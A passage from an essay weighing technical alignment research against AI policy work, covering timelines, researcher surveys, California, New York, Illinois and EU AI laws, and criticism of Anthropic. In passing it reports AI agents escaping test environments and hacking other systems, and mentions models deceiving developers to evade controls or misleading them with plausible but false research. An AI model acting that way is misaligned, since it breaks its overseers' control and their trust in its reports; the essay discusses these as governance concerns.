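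Other policies become more important as alignment gets easier. An AI that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a terrorist or a dictator. In a comment on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, Matthew Barnett advised concentrating on misuse and war if alignment is easy. Karthik Tadepalli replied that Barnett's optimism and the post's pessimism both led to more work on governance. Tadepalli was right about the choice between fields, but a policy specialist choosing between drafting a pause and drafting rules on misuse still needs to know whether the optimism or the pessimism is correct.

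### How soon, and who will do the research?

*My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Anyone who holds a view like that has to plan for both next year and twenty years from now. In the simple model, if only one year remains, the field completes 600 researcher-years and needs four more years to finish. Neither a student starting a doctorate nor a treaty that takes five years to negotiate will help in that case. Short timelines therefore favour people who are already in position, such as a researcher inside an AI company or an official with the authority to act. With 15 years left, it makes sense to train people for either career.

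Short timelines also affect the break-even formula for buying time. A person who switches to policy gives up fewer years of research, so a smaller delay makes up for the loss, but they also have less time to bring the delay about.

Automation could matter more than any of this. Suppose AI assistants make each researcher five times as productive in the last of the three years. The field then completes 600 × 2 + 600 × 5 = 4,200 researcher-years, more than enough without any delay or recruitment. This works only if the assistants' results are sound. If a model deliberately misleads its developers, or just produces plausible but wrong results, the field could count thousands of researcher-years without solving the problem.

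Carlsmith thinks capability restraint will be harder to automate than research because it depends so much on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that humans should move into policy and leave the research to machines, since somebody has to make the automated researchers safe first. Carlsmith considers serious work on that extremely worthwhile even if alignment is hard. Carlsmith's employer does this kind of research, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Policy that provides more time also remains useful, because even automated researchers will need it.

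### Can political will change?

Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint, but thinks people are too quick to assume it can't grow. Attitudes may change a great deal as AI disrupts more lives. National regulation looks comparatively achievable, since governments already make airlines and nuclear plants prove they are safe. International restraint is much harder, but people who compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic about it.

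In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example where that isn't so. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose, using invented values, that your country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival races, racing is worth 50 to you and holding back 20, so you race. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 50 but holding back is worth 67.5, so you hold back too. Each country wants to do what the other does, so a credible promise to hold back can change the outcome.

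The example's result depends on its assumptions. A country that valued the shared world at only 50 would race regardless, and so would one that didn't believe the extinction figures. Technical researchers therefore have some influence over political will, because good evidence about the danger could change how governments see their options.

Carlsmith thinks the short supply chain for advanced AI chips would help an agreement last, but worries that improvements in training methods could undermine it. At recent rates of improvement, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do it in about four and a half. Carlsmith therefore expects that a large coalition could keep up a pause for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts that one could last for decades. A few years would be enough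 if safety takes 3,000 researcher-years, but far from enough if it takes 30,000.

Dalrymple is more pessimistic about a deal, though more optimistic about alignment. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks a general slowdown stopped being viable once China set out to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. But China may not succeed, and if it takes ten years to do so, the supply chain will still give governments some control in the meantime.

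### Is the disagreement mainly technical?

People in AI safety have argued about this for years. In the comments on *Global online debate on the governance of AI* (CarolineJ, 2018), Ben Pace wrote that a person's understanding of the alignment problem determines about 90% of the variance in strategy. A commenter who appears to be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that people who share a view of how hard alignment is still disagree enormously, and that more of the disagreement comes from political questions, such as what different groups might agree to, how conflicts unfold, and what happens inside an organisation that is only nominally committed to safety.

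Nobody has measured the shares, and Pace's 90% was more a figure of speech than an estimate. But the 2026 dispute fits the reply better. Russell and Garriga-Alonso both think alignment is achievable, but Russell concludes that companies won't achieve it unless governments force them to, while Garriga-Alonso expects current strategies to be enough. Carlsmith and MIRI both take seriously the possibility that alignment is extremely hard, but disagree about whether a pause could last for decades. A commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform* adds that someone who thinks the risk is low may still want strong government involvement if ending the race would lower the risk further.

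Pace was right that technical facts limit the sensible options. If nobody can align a superintelligence within 50 years, a two-year pause isn't a solution, however well diplomats negotiate it. But much of the choice between Greenblatt's plans depends on things an interpretability result can't show, such as whether a company will give up a six-month lead or whether the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

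## How do technical researchers see policy work, and are they right?

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of technical researchers how useful they think policy work is, but several surveys and interview studies cover related questions. In these studies, many technical researchers want governments to do more about AI, which doesn't fit the stereotype of engineers who think politics is a waste of time. They are much less sure that governments will do it well.

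### What researchers have said

The best-known survey is from 2024, which is old for this field. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, recruited nearly all the researchers by posting on LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most of the researchers were under 30, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. On a five-point scale, they most often chose "somewhat disagree" for the statement that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

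Those answers are consistent, since people who think their work is behind schedule have a reason to want more time. But we can't infer from them what the respondents thought of policy specialists, because a researcher can want a pause and still think the people campaigning for one are bad at it. Some well-known researchers have since become more optimistic about alignment, as Transformer reported, so researchers might answer the same questions differently today.

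Opinion was more divided in FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from March 2023 to February 2024. Seven people stressed the need to get regulation passed, most often a requirement that companies test new models before release. Two said they weren't enthusiastic about regulation. Asked about the field's mistakes, three named its neglect of policy and public outreach, while three others thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. These counts include only people who raised each point, so the rest didn't necessarily disagree. The sample included nobody from MIRI, which was about to make policy its priority.

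Jamie Bernardi, an interviewee, blamed the neglect of policy on a general mistrust of governments in the circles around LessWrong. Holly Elmore suspected that people had convinced themselves the work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Elmore campaigns for a pause, so this is partly a policy specialist's view of technical researchers.

Nora Belrose argued against a pause, saying it would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on weak models, push AI development into places with looser rules, and make progress more sudden once it ended. The point about weak models is a good objection to MIRI's draft agreement but applies less to *AI 2040*, where the pause comes only once AIs match the best human experts.

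The most recent interviews are in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and colleagues invited 182 people in 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, three worked elsewhere in industry, two worked at nonprofits, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The researchers weren't looking for safety researchers in particular, so the study is about technical people more broadly.

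They asked about AI that automates AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks. The group split over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Even supporters saw problems with defining a red line, checking that companies respect it and choosing when to introduce it. According to the study's abstract, almost all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent. In the detailed results, only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, though often without being asked. These findings can both be true, because someone can want both transparency and red lines.

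*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* comes closest to asking technical researchers directly about the value of policy work. It asked 50 blog readers with experience in alignment to value different achievements relative to one extra technical researcher from a training programme such as MATS. According to figures a commenter quoted from the results, respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy as much as $8.1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, and an extra researcher as much as $125,000, which makes the improvement worth about 65 researchers. A five-point improvement meant moving from a middling outcome to one better than 55% of the possibilities, by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome.

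The commenter thought this absurdly low, given that the American government can make binding rules for all the leading companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2–5 million, and that $8 million might well buy such an improvement. The author also compared people with policy experience to people with technical experience, and their answers hardly differed. This is the only direct comparison available, and it doesn't show technical people valuing policy less, but it is weak evidence because everyone in the sample knew alignment and read the same blog.

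Other surveys did not cover policy work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, none of them about policy work, and only about a tenth of the experts were safety researchers. *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 poll with 1,444 votes, reports opinions on animal suffering and deceptive AI but none on policy. Bo and colleagues also didn't ask about policy work.

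### Four laws

Technical researchers who doubt policy tend to say it is too slow, too vague, too weak for the danger, or made by people who don't understand AI. For years these complaints were hard to test because there were hardly any laws on advanced AI, but now there are at least four.

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block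 market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

| Law | What it requires or allows | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Companies choose their own limits on risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Companies choose their own limits on risk |
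| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No compulsory audits before 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No ceiling on how capable a model may be |

### Too slow

In 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, people worried that AI would advance faster than human attempts to understand or control it, including regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was less than a year old, but did not gain powers over the companies that make such models until more than five years later. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are still over a year away, and some researchers think AI could be doing most office work by then.

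American states have moved faster than the complaint suggests. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later, and the new law took effect three months after that. The legislature had already passed SB 1047, so the extra year was due to a political decision, not slow drafting.

Policy work sometimes moves slowly because companies oppose it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 included industry and 12 included civil society. A technical researcher who concludes that officials need to work faster may have misdiagnosed the problem, because a company that benefits from delay will try to cause it.

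But some delay is harder to excuse. The same post gives the example of DNA synthesis screening, where companies that make DNA to order check that they aren't helping someone build a dangerous virus. Screening costs relatively little, people have recommended it for years, and even the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but in mid-2026 it still wasn't compulsory in the United States. If a measure this easy takes so long, researchers have good reason to doubt that a difficult one will arrive in time.

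### Too vague

One of Field and colleagues' interviewees described a real dilemma: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. California's law, for example, uses the amount of computing power in training, which makes it clear who has to comply but is a poor test of which models are dangerous. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number that a company can calculate and an inspector can check. But DeepSeek-R1 used about a twenty-fifth of that, and MIRI's draft agreement would ban training at a hundredth of it.

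The law sets no numerical standard for how safe is safe enough. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges catastrophic risk, and then follow it. This is vague, and an alignment researcher might complain about the missing number, but it is missing partly because technical researchers haven't yet produced the test of safety that a stricter rule would need.

The incident rules are vague, but better drafting could fix that. The civil servant in the earlier example was trying to define "serious", and California had to define "critical". Under its law, losing control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. As the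 think tank analyst feared, a company might therefore not have to report an agent that broke out of a test environment and hacked another firm's computers without injuring anyone.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such escapes, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly that month. But some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law has a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do.

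### Too weak for the danger

This complaint is the best supported. None of the four laws limits how capable AI may become, and none requires a company to show that a model is aligned before training a more powerful one. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor agreed to in December follows California's approach and omits the ban.

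The American fines are also small. In the earlier example of the alignment tax, even a $40 million penalty wasn't enough by itself to change the company's decision. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which is large enough to affect a decision.

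Even Europe's power to restrict sales has an important limit, because a ban on selling a model does little to deter a company that doesn't intend to sell it. Of the 25 researchers in the 2026 study, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems to themselves. California's law does a little better, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries don't restrict what developers do, but they bring the question of risk to the state's attention.

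This is close to what several sceptics of red lines wanted. One told Field and colleagues, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". So a researcher who prefers transparency can't fairly dismiss the American laws for being mainly about transparency, though someone who thinks alignment needs another 40 years of research can, because incident reporting won't provide that time.

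People between those positions should ask whether modest laws can reduce the risk at all. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, which gave the best company, Anthropic, 35% for risk management. A company that adopted every good practice SaferAI found in the industry would score 59%. A law that made companies adopt each other's best practices could therefore improve on the current leader's score without any new research. But the ratings measure practices, and nobody knows how much a 24-point rise would lower the chance of a disaster.

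The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Five years earlier, he thought solving misalignment would take some brilliant fundamental insight. Now he thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right, even rather dull rules are worth having, provided someone enforces them.

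Enforcement is the main uncertainty. The post's author, who runs a think tank that lobbies for AI safety, fears that even companies that plainly break the AI Act could face no meaningful penalties, and sees Europe's law on social media as a precedent. The planned investigations are a first sign that this fear is too gloomy, but they could end without fines. In the FAR AI interviews, David Krueger made a related point about speed limits, which are law but which most drivers treat as a suggestion. He expected people to be strongly tempted to use AI for more and more things, so they may not follow a rule they don't consider legitimate.

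### Made by people who don't understand AI

There is plenty of evidence that many politicians don't understand the risks. Krueger said that people fill gaps in their knowledge of AI with "wildly optimistic assumptions". The political-will post estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met at international forums don't know that serious people are worried about catastrophe. By the same author's count, 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7%, have spoken publicly about human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one contained the word "takeover".

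These figures are about politicians, diplomats and the groups that lobby them, most of whom are not AI policy specialists. The specialists are often well informed. California's definition of a critical incident includes a model that deceives its own developer, which was an obscure worry among alignment researchers ten years ago. Someone who understood the research got it into a statute. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has found things about OpenAI's models that few people outside the company could have found.

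Technical people are also less well informed about safety than this complaint assumes. In Field's 2025 survey, 63% of the AI experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as power and self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that academics seemed to know less about AI that improves itself than many members of the public, "or even politicians". Machine learning experts can usually explain to an official how a model works, but they can't necessarily explain why it might be dangerous.

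In 2022, Oliver Habryka feared that legislators who demanded transparent AI would make the systems less transparent. That hasn't happened so far. The state laws require companies to disclose their plans and accidents, not to explain every decision a model makes. That was a sensible choice, because nobody can yet fully explain a large model. Officials could still write bad technical rules, particularly in a hurry after an accident. Technical researchers could help prevent this by advising on drafts. Krueger suggests that they tell officials what a rule can and can't achieve. For example, they could advise a government that wants to stop people from using AI agents for mass political manipulation on whether banning that use is enough or whether it has to control who gets the agents.

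### Expecting too much

Some technical researchers make the opposite mistake and assume that governments will step in when it matters. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, people suggested that a government might stop companies from keeping research-automating AI to themselves. One researcher at a leading company thought that "the FBI would raid them". That may be true, but an agency needs a legal reason to raid a company, some idea of what to look for, and someone who knows what to do with whatever it finds. None of the three state laws deals with seizing a model.

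Researchers may also trust international bodies too much. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that they had more trust than the American public in organisations such as the United Nations and the European Union to shape AI in the public interest. They had relatively little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked, whereas the public rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions. The survey is old and covered AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. But an international body could restrain AI only if the great powers, and probably their armed forces, agreed to it.

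In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, noticed a more specific version of this problem. Technical and governance researchers were each relying on the other group to do something it wasn't planning to do. Governance researchers had shown Dai a small sample of their unpublished documents, which all seemed to assume that a safe AI could compete with unsafe ones if companies spent a reasonable amount on safety. Governments would then need to stop companies from neglecting safety in a race. But technical researchers were saying that a safe and competitive AI might be impossible at any feasible cost. In that case, the world would need to stop or limit AI development, which would take much stronger coordination than the documents discussed.

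One reader said this matched their impression of governance researchers who weren't close to technical work. Another placed their views between Dai's and a typical governance researcher's, and estimated the chance of such extreme cooperation at about 5%. This reader wanted more people to work on it, but was happy for a good number of governance researchers to keep building credibility with more likely and less drastic ideas.

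Dai doubted that technical researchers would tell governance researchers how hard the problem was, although this was the obvious remedy. Dai knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think the task was too difficult. Another person admitted privately that they had little idea how their research would lead to a safe AI, but as far as Dai knew, they had never written this publicly. Most technical researchers probably didn't think they were responsible for producing evidence that their task was impossible. Technical researchers who complained that policy was too timid had therefore partly caused that timidity by not speaking up.

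The gap Dai described between the two communities has mostly closed, and the policy field no longer discusses only races to the bottom. By 2026, people who worry about the hardest version of alignment had written a draft treaty, a detailed plan for a slowdown and several studies of how to inspect data centres. Governance researchers had done much of the work on inspection.

The gap between the two communities and governments is still wide, though narrower than in 2019. In September 2026 America announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account AI should stay "always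 under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this.

A technical researcher in 2019 would probably have been surprised to learn that the two presidents would one day discuss the subject at all. But the proposals researchers are counting on need a register of AI chips, foreign inspectors in data centres and a shared limit on training, and neither government has publicly offered any of these. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that *AI 2040* depends on an agreement by 2029.

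The Cold War offers some encouragement and some reason for caution. America and the Soviet Union agreed to set up an emergency hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which were fairly easy to detect from a distance. They didn't agree to limit the weapons themselves until 1972, after both countries had satellites that could count missile silos. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are training.

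## How do policy specialists see technical research, and are they right?

Nobody seems to have surveyed policy specialists about technical research either. The evidence is a forum user's account of a few conversations, some essays, an open letter, and the arguments that followed *AI 2040*. Four opinions recur: that researchers will deliver a solution, that no technical result could be enough, that company researchers serve their companies, and that technical people misread politics. Practitioners, governance researchers and advocates disagree about them.

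### Will researchers deliver a solution?

In 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on pausing AI. One contributor had spoken to about five people in or near government, and noticed that they described the problem differently from the people writing in the debate. Those five thought the main task was to get every big lab to put time and money into safety (the "alignment tax"), with none skimping to get ahead. The American version of this view also included a strong wish to keep China from ever taking the lead.

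This plan assumes that technical researchers are roughly on course to produce a method that companies could adopt if they accepted the tax. The contributor found technical researchers far less sure of that. Governance researchers at organisations such as Rethink Priorities were also unsure, and talked about slowing or stopping AI instead. So the disagreement was partly between practitioners and the governance researchers who hope to advise them. In 2019, Wei Dai had found the same assumption in governance researchers' drafts. Five conversations are limited evidence, but they suggest that governance researchers had since dropped the assumption and that practitioners hadn't heard. One reader thought the gap was worth analysing, but preferably not in public.

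The officials were too optimistic about the research. When AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers the following year, the most common answer was that the field was somewhat off track. Some policy specialists agree. The think tank CFG argues that the methods companies rely on, including training on human ratings, capability tests and interpretability, all have fundamental limits. It also argues that current methods often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it.

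But the officials were right to worry about whether technical research would get enough resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. It dissolved the team in charge in May 2024. Nobody knew whether a fifth would have been enough, and the company didn't stick with the plan long enough to find out.

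Officials also have a practical reason to treat alignment as an expense, since a legislature can make companies spend money but can't order a discovery. The mistake is to have no plan for the case where no amount of money is enough. Technical researchers could correct that fairly easily by telling officials who ask what safety costs that nobody knows, and that a way to make the most powerful systems safe may not yet exist.

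### A problem that no technical result will end

Other people on the policy side think a technical solution wouldn't be enough even if researchers found one. An early example is *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*, a 2022 forum post by a doctoral student in law who already had a degree in AI. While studying AI-generated evidence in criminal cases, the student kept finding systems with faults that looked easy to fix. The student interviewed the people involved and found that they also knew how to fix the faults, but hadn't because an unsafe system was faster and cheaper to sell.

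The student also argued that law builds on itself slowly. An English case of 1569 about what counts as a slave influenced one in 1763 about whether a slave could inherit, which influenced another in 1824. So if we want good AI law in 50 years, the student said, we can't wait 45 years to begin. That is a good reason to start now, but people who expect superintelligence by 2030 won't find it very encouraging.

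A 2025 essay on LessWrong extended this into a general view of AI safety as an institutional challenge that never ends. Its author was a technical safety researcher, so policy people aren't the only ones who hold this view. The author thought that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people who triggered it are unlikely to have been following the best safety practice of the time. In the comments, the author added that existing alignment methods were more likely than not good enough, and that further progress at the leading companies would bring powerful AI sooner and make its misuse more dangerous.

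An alignment researcher replied that the essay had conflated two claims. The researcher agreed that institutions aren't ready, but thought the claim that alignment is easy was badly wrong about future systems. To avoid extinction, the researcher argued, people must either never build superintelligence or do two hard things: invent adequate safety practices and get everyone to follow them. The researcher compared this with biology, where inventing the most secure kind of laboratory wasn't a waste of time, even though some laboratories handle dangerous viruses with too few precautions. The researcher thought one group should make such laboratories cheap and easy to use while another campaigns for people to use them.

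An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the claim about alignment. Suppose ten companies build powerful AI. Eight follow best practice, and the two that ignore it each have a 20% chance of a serious accident. The table gives the expected number of accidents.

| | Best practice leaves a 1% risk | Best practice leaves a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| The two careless companies start to comply | 0.10 | 1.50 |
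| Researchers halve the risk that best practice leaves | 0.44 | 1.00 |

If best practice works well, nearly all the danger comes from the two careless companies, and enforcement is much more valuable than further research. If it barely works, enforcement achieves little, because companies that comply are still using inadequate methods, and the accident could easily happen at one of the many careful companies. The answer to the essay's question about who will trigger a catastrophe therefore depends on how well best practice works.

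The two also disagreed about what technical researchers believe. The essay's author thought that most people working on subjects like interpretability and deception behave as if a technical solution would be enough. The alignment researcher asked for an example, and pointed out that MIRI had left technical work for policy and that Christiano's Alignment Research Center had produced METR. A reader of the law student's post had come close to that view in 2022, suggesting that an aligned AI might be expected to make governance unnecessary through some decisive act, such as destroying all the world's advanced chips, though the reader called this a bit of a stretch.

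Another technical researcher in the 2025 discussion broadly agreed with the essay. This person worked on technical safety because they were better at it, but gave nearly all their donations to governance, and thought most technical researchers around Berkeley felt much the same. Kokotajlo, who came to policy from OpenAI, gave Lawfare a list of the problems superintelligence would bring, in order of priority. Alignment research is mainly about the first, loss of control. The others are concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with bioweapons.

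The institutional view is right about what has to follow a technical success, and most technical researchers who have commented seem to accept that part. But it gives much weaker support for doing less research.

### Do company researchers serve their companies?

Advocates are often more suspicious of where the research happens. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

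In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety called the signatories a rare coalition, which is fair. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, both signed. Six days later, the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures.

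The statement's website displays 92 names. Many are advocates, including the founders of ControlAI and PauseAI, and several are technical researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger. A former prime minister of Nepal is on the list, but nobody gives a current government job or an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People at those places may agree but have reasons not to sign. Still, the statement can't be taken as the opinion of policy specialists in general, or as an attack by policy people on technical ones.

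The criticism is also mainly about company decisions and lobbying, not research. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three charges. Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning of its dangers. In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. It also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Executives decide on the first two, and policy practitioners do the lobbying. The criticism still touches researchers because their work makes the company's safety branding believable.

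Anthropic had already defended itself on some of this in October, after someone leaked its draft of a federal AI safety bill. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the text put ideas the company had long advocated into legislative language, at the request of policymakers. It left out some things Anthropic would eventually like, including proposals from chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, which were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people understand a circulated bill as a request, whatever else its drafters might like. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That complaint is serious because California, New York and Illinois now have laws that such a bill could override.

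Leaders of AI companies also defend themselves by arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, discusses this defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2026). He admits he isn't confident what the right course is in such circumstances, but argues that anyone who takes on the job has a duty to do everything possible to change them. This position is more careful than the one he signed. The companies have done something to meet that duty, though not everything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 of their employees had petitioned for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate on it internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition.

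Technical staff at AI companies have made similar criticisms. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about winning than about safety. According to Soares, Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon hadn't been talking mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon quickly rejected that account.

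The critics want different things, however. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety", but her long-standing objection is that the company worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse today. Soares wants it to worry much more about catastrophe, so satisfying one of them would probably annoy the other.

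Some of the research does serve the company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. If a reputation for safety added even 1% to that valuation, the reputation was worth $15 billion. A company in that position has good reason to fund safety research and equally good reason to withhold a result that would frighten investors. But the company's motives don't determine whether a result is true or useful. A method that stops models from deceiving people works just as well if the company published it to impress shareholders.

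Companies pay for most trials of their own drugs, and regulators have long used the results because they can demand the underlying data. Officials who read AI companies' research mostly can't do that yet, and evaluators given access by the companies can publish only what remains after redaction. For a practitioner, these limits are a better reason for caution than doubts about the researchers' sincerity.

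### Do technical people misread politics?

Anton Leicht, who thinks a badly run popular movement could do harm, is the best-known critic of how the safety field does politics. He used to work in German politics, lobbying and AI policy, according to Roots of Progress' short profile *Anton Leicht*, and 80,000 Hours introduces him as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He mainly criticises safety policy organisations, but his criticism also involves technical researchers because they share donors, friends and arguments with those organisations.

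In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that groups worried about advanced AI had seen an opportunity after ChatGPT and attempted more than it allowed. Two months later, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he compared the field to Intel in 1985, when the company had to give up the memory chips that had made it successful. He wrote that politics had changed and that the methods of 2023 were obsolete.

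He warned against rebranding AI safety as AI security. If Saul, head of AI safety, has spent years asking Congress for limits on AI, and Paul, head of AI security, turns up with the same requests, people will notice. Paul then needs a better explanation than that Republicans like the word "security". A reader agreed and tried to supply one, arguing that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us, and that only the second concern moves governments in a period of rivalry.

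Britain had tried its own rebranding three days before the essay appeared, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change seems to have done the institute little harm. A new name is fine if the work has actually changed too, and the institute's best-known results since then are about hacking, which is clearly a security problem.

Other readers questioned how much good political skill can do. One quoted a historian's account of the American scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. To be heard at all, they had to accept nuclear deterrence, and when equally qualified scientists testified against a ban, the public stopped seeing any of them as neutral experts. The Senate did approve a limited ban in 1963, by 80 votes to 19, but the warning applies to AI, where Turing Award winners are on most sides of the debate. In a separate LessWrong discussion,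 someone complained that outsiders think AI safety is only about stopping AI from killing everyone. A reader replied that this was a decent summary of their own view and, unsexy or not, what they cared about. Advice on messaging won't satisfy someone who thinks a different message would mean abandoning that concern.

Leicht was right about 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Since he wrote, though, three American states have passed laws on advanced AI. All three laws require much less than many safety advocates want, which fits his view that the ambitions were too large. But their passage is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole approach was finished. A week after the critique, Leicht used his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, to propose a more varied set of safety organisations that could take more risks without endangering one another. The coalition against Anthropic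 is certainly varied, although its members oppose the company without agreeing on a policy.

Leicht makes a more specific complaint about technical work itself in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, which lists four threats to the use of evaluations in policy: their ties to the wider safety movement, incentives that favour less helpful tests, results that people easily misread, and a growing habit of not acting on results. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical" rating is now a good example of the last. The company's safeguards may well be adequate, but officials who watched the release will be a little less alarmed by the next worrying test result.

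### How people in policy received Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a useful case because several of its authors came from technical work and wrote about treaties, elections and chip inspections. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, had moved from alignment research to drafting bills by 2023.

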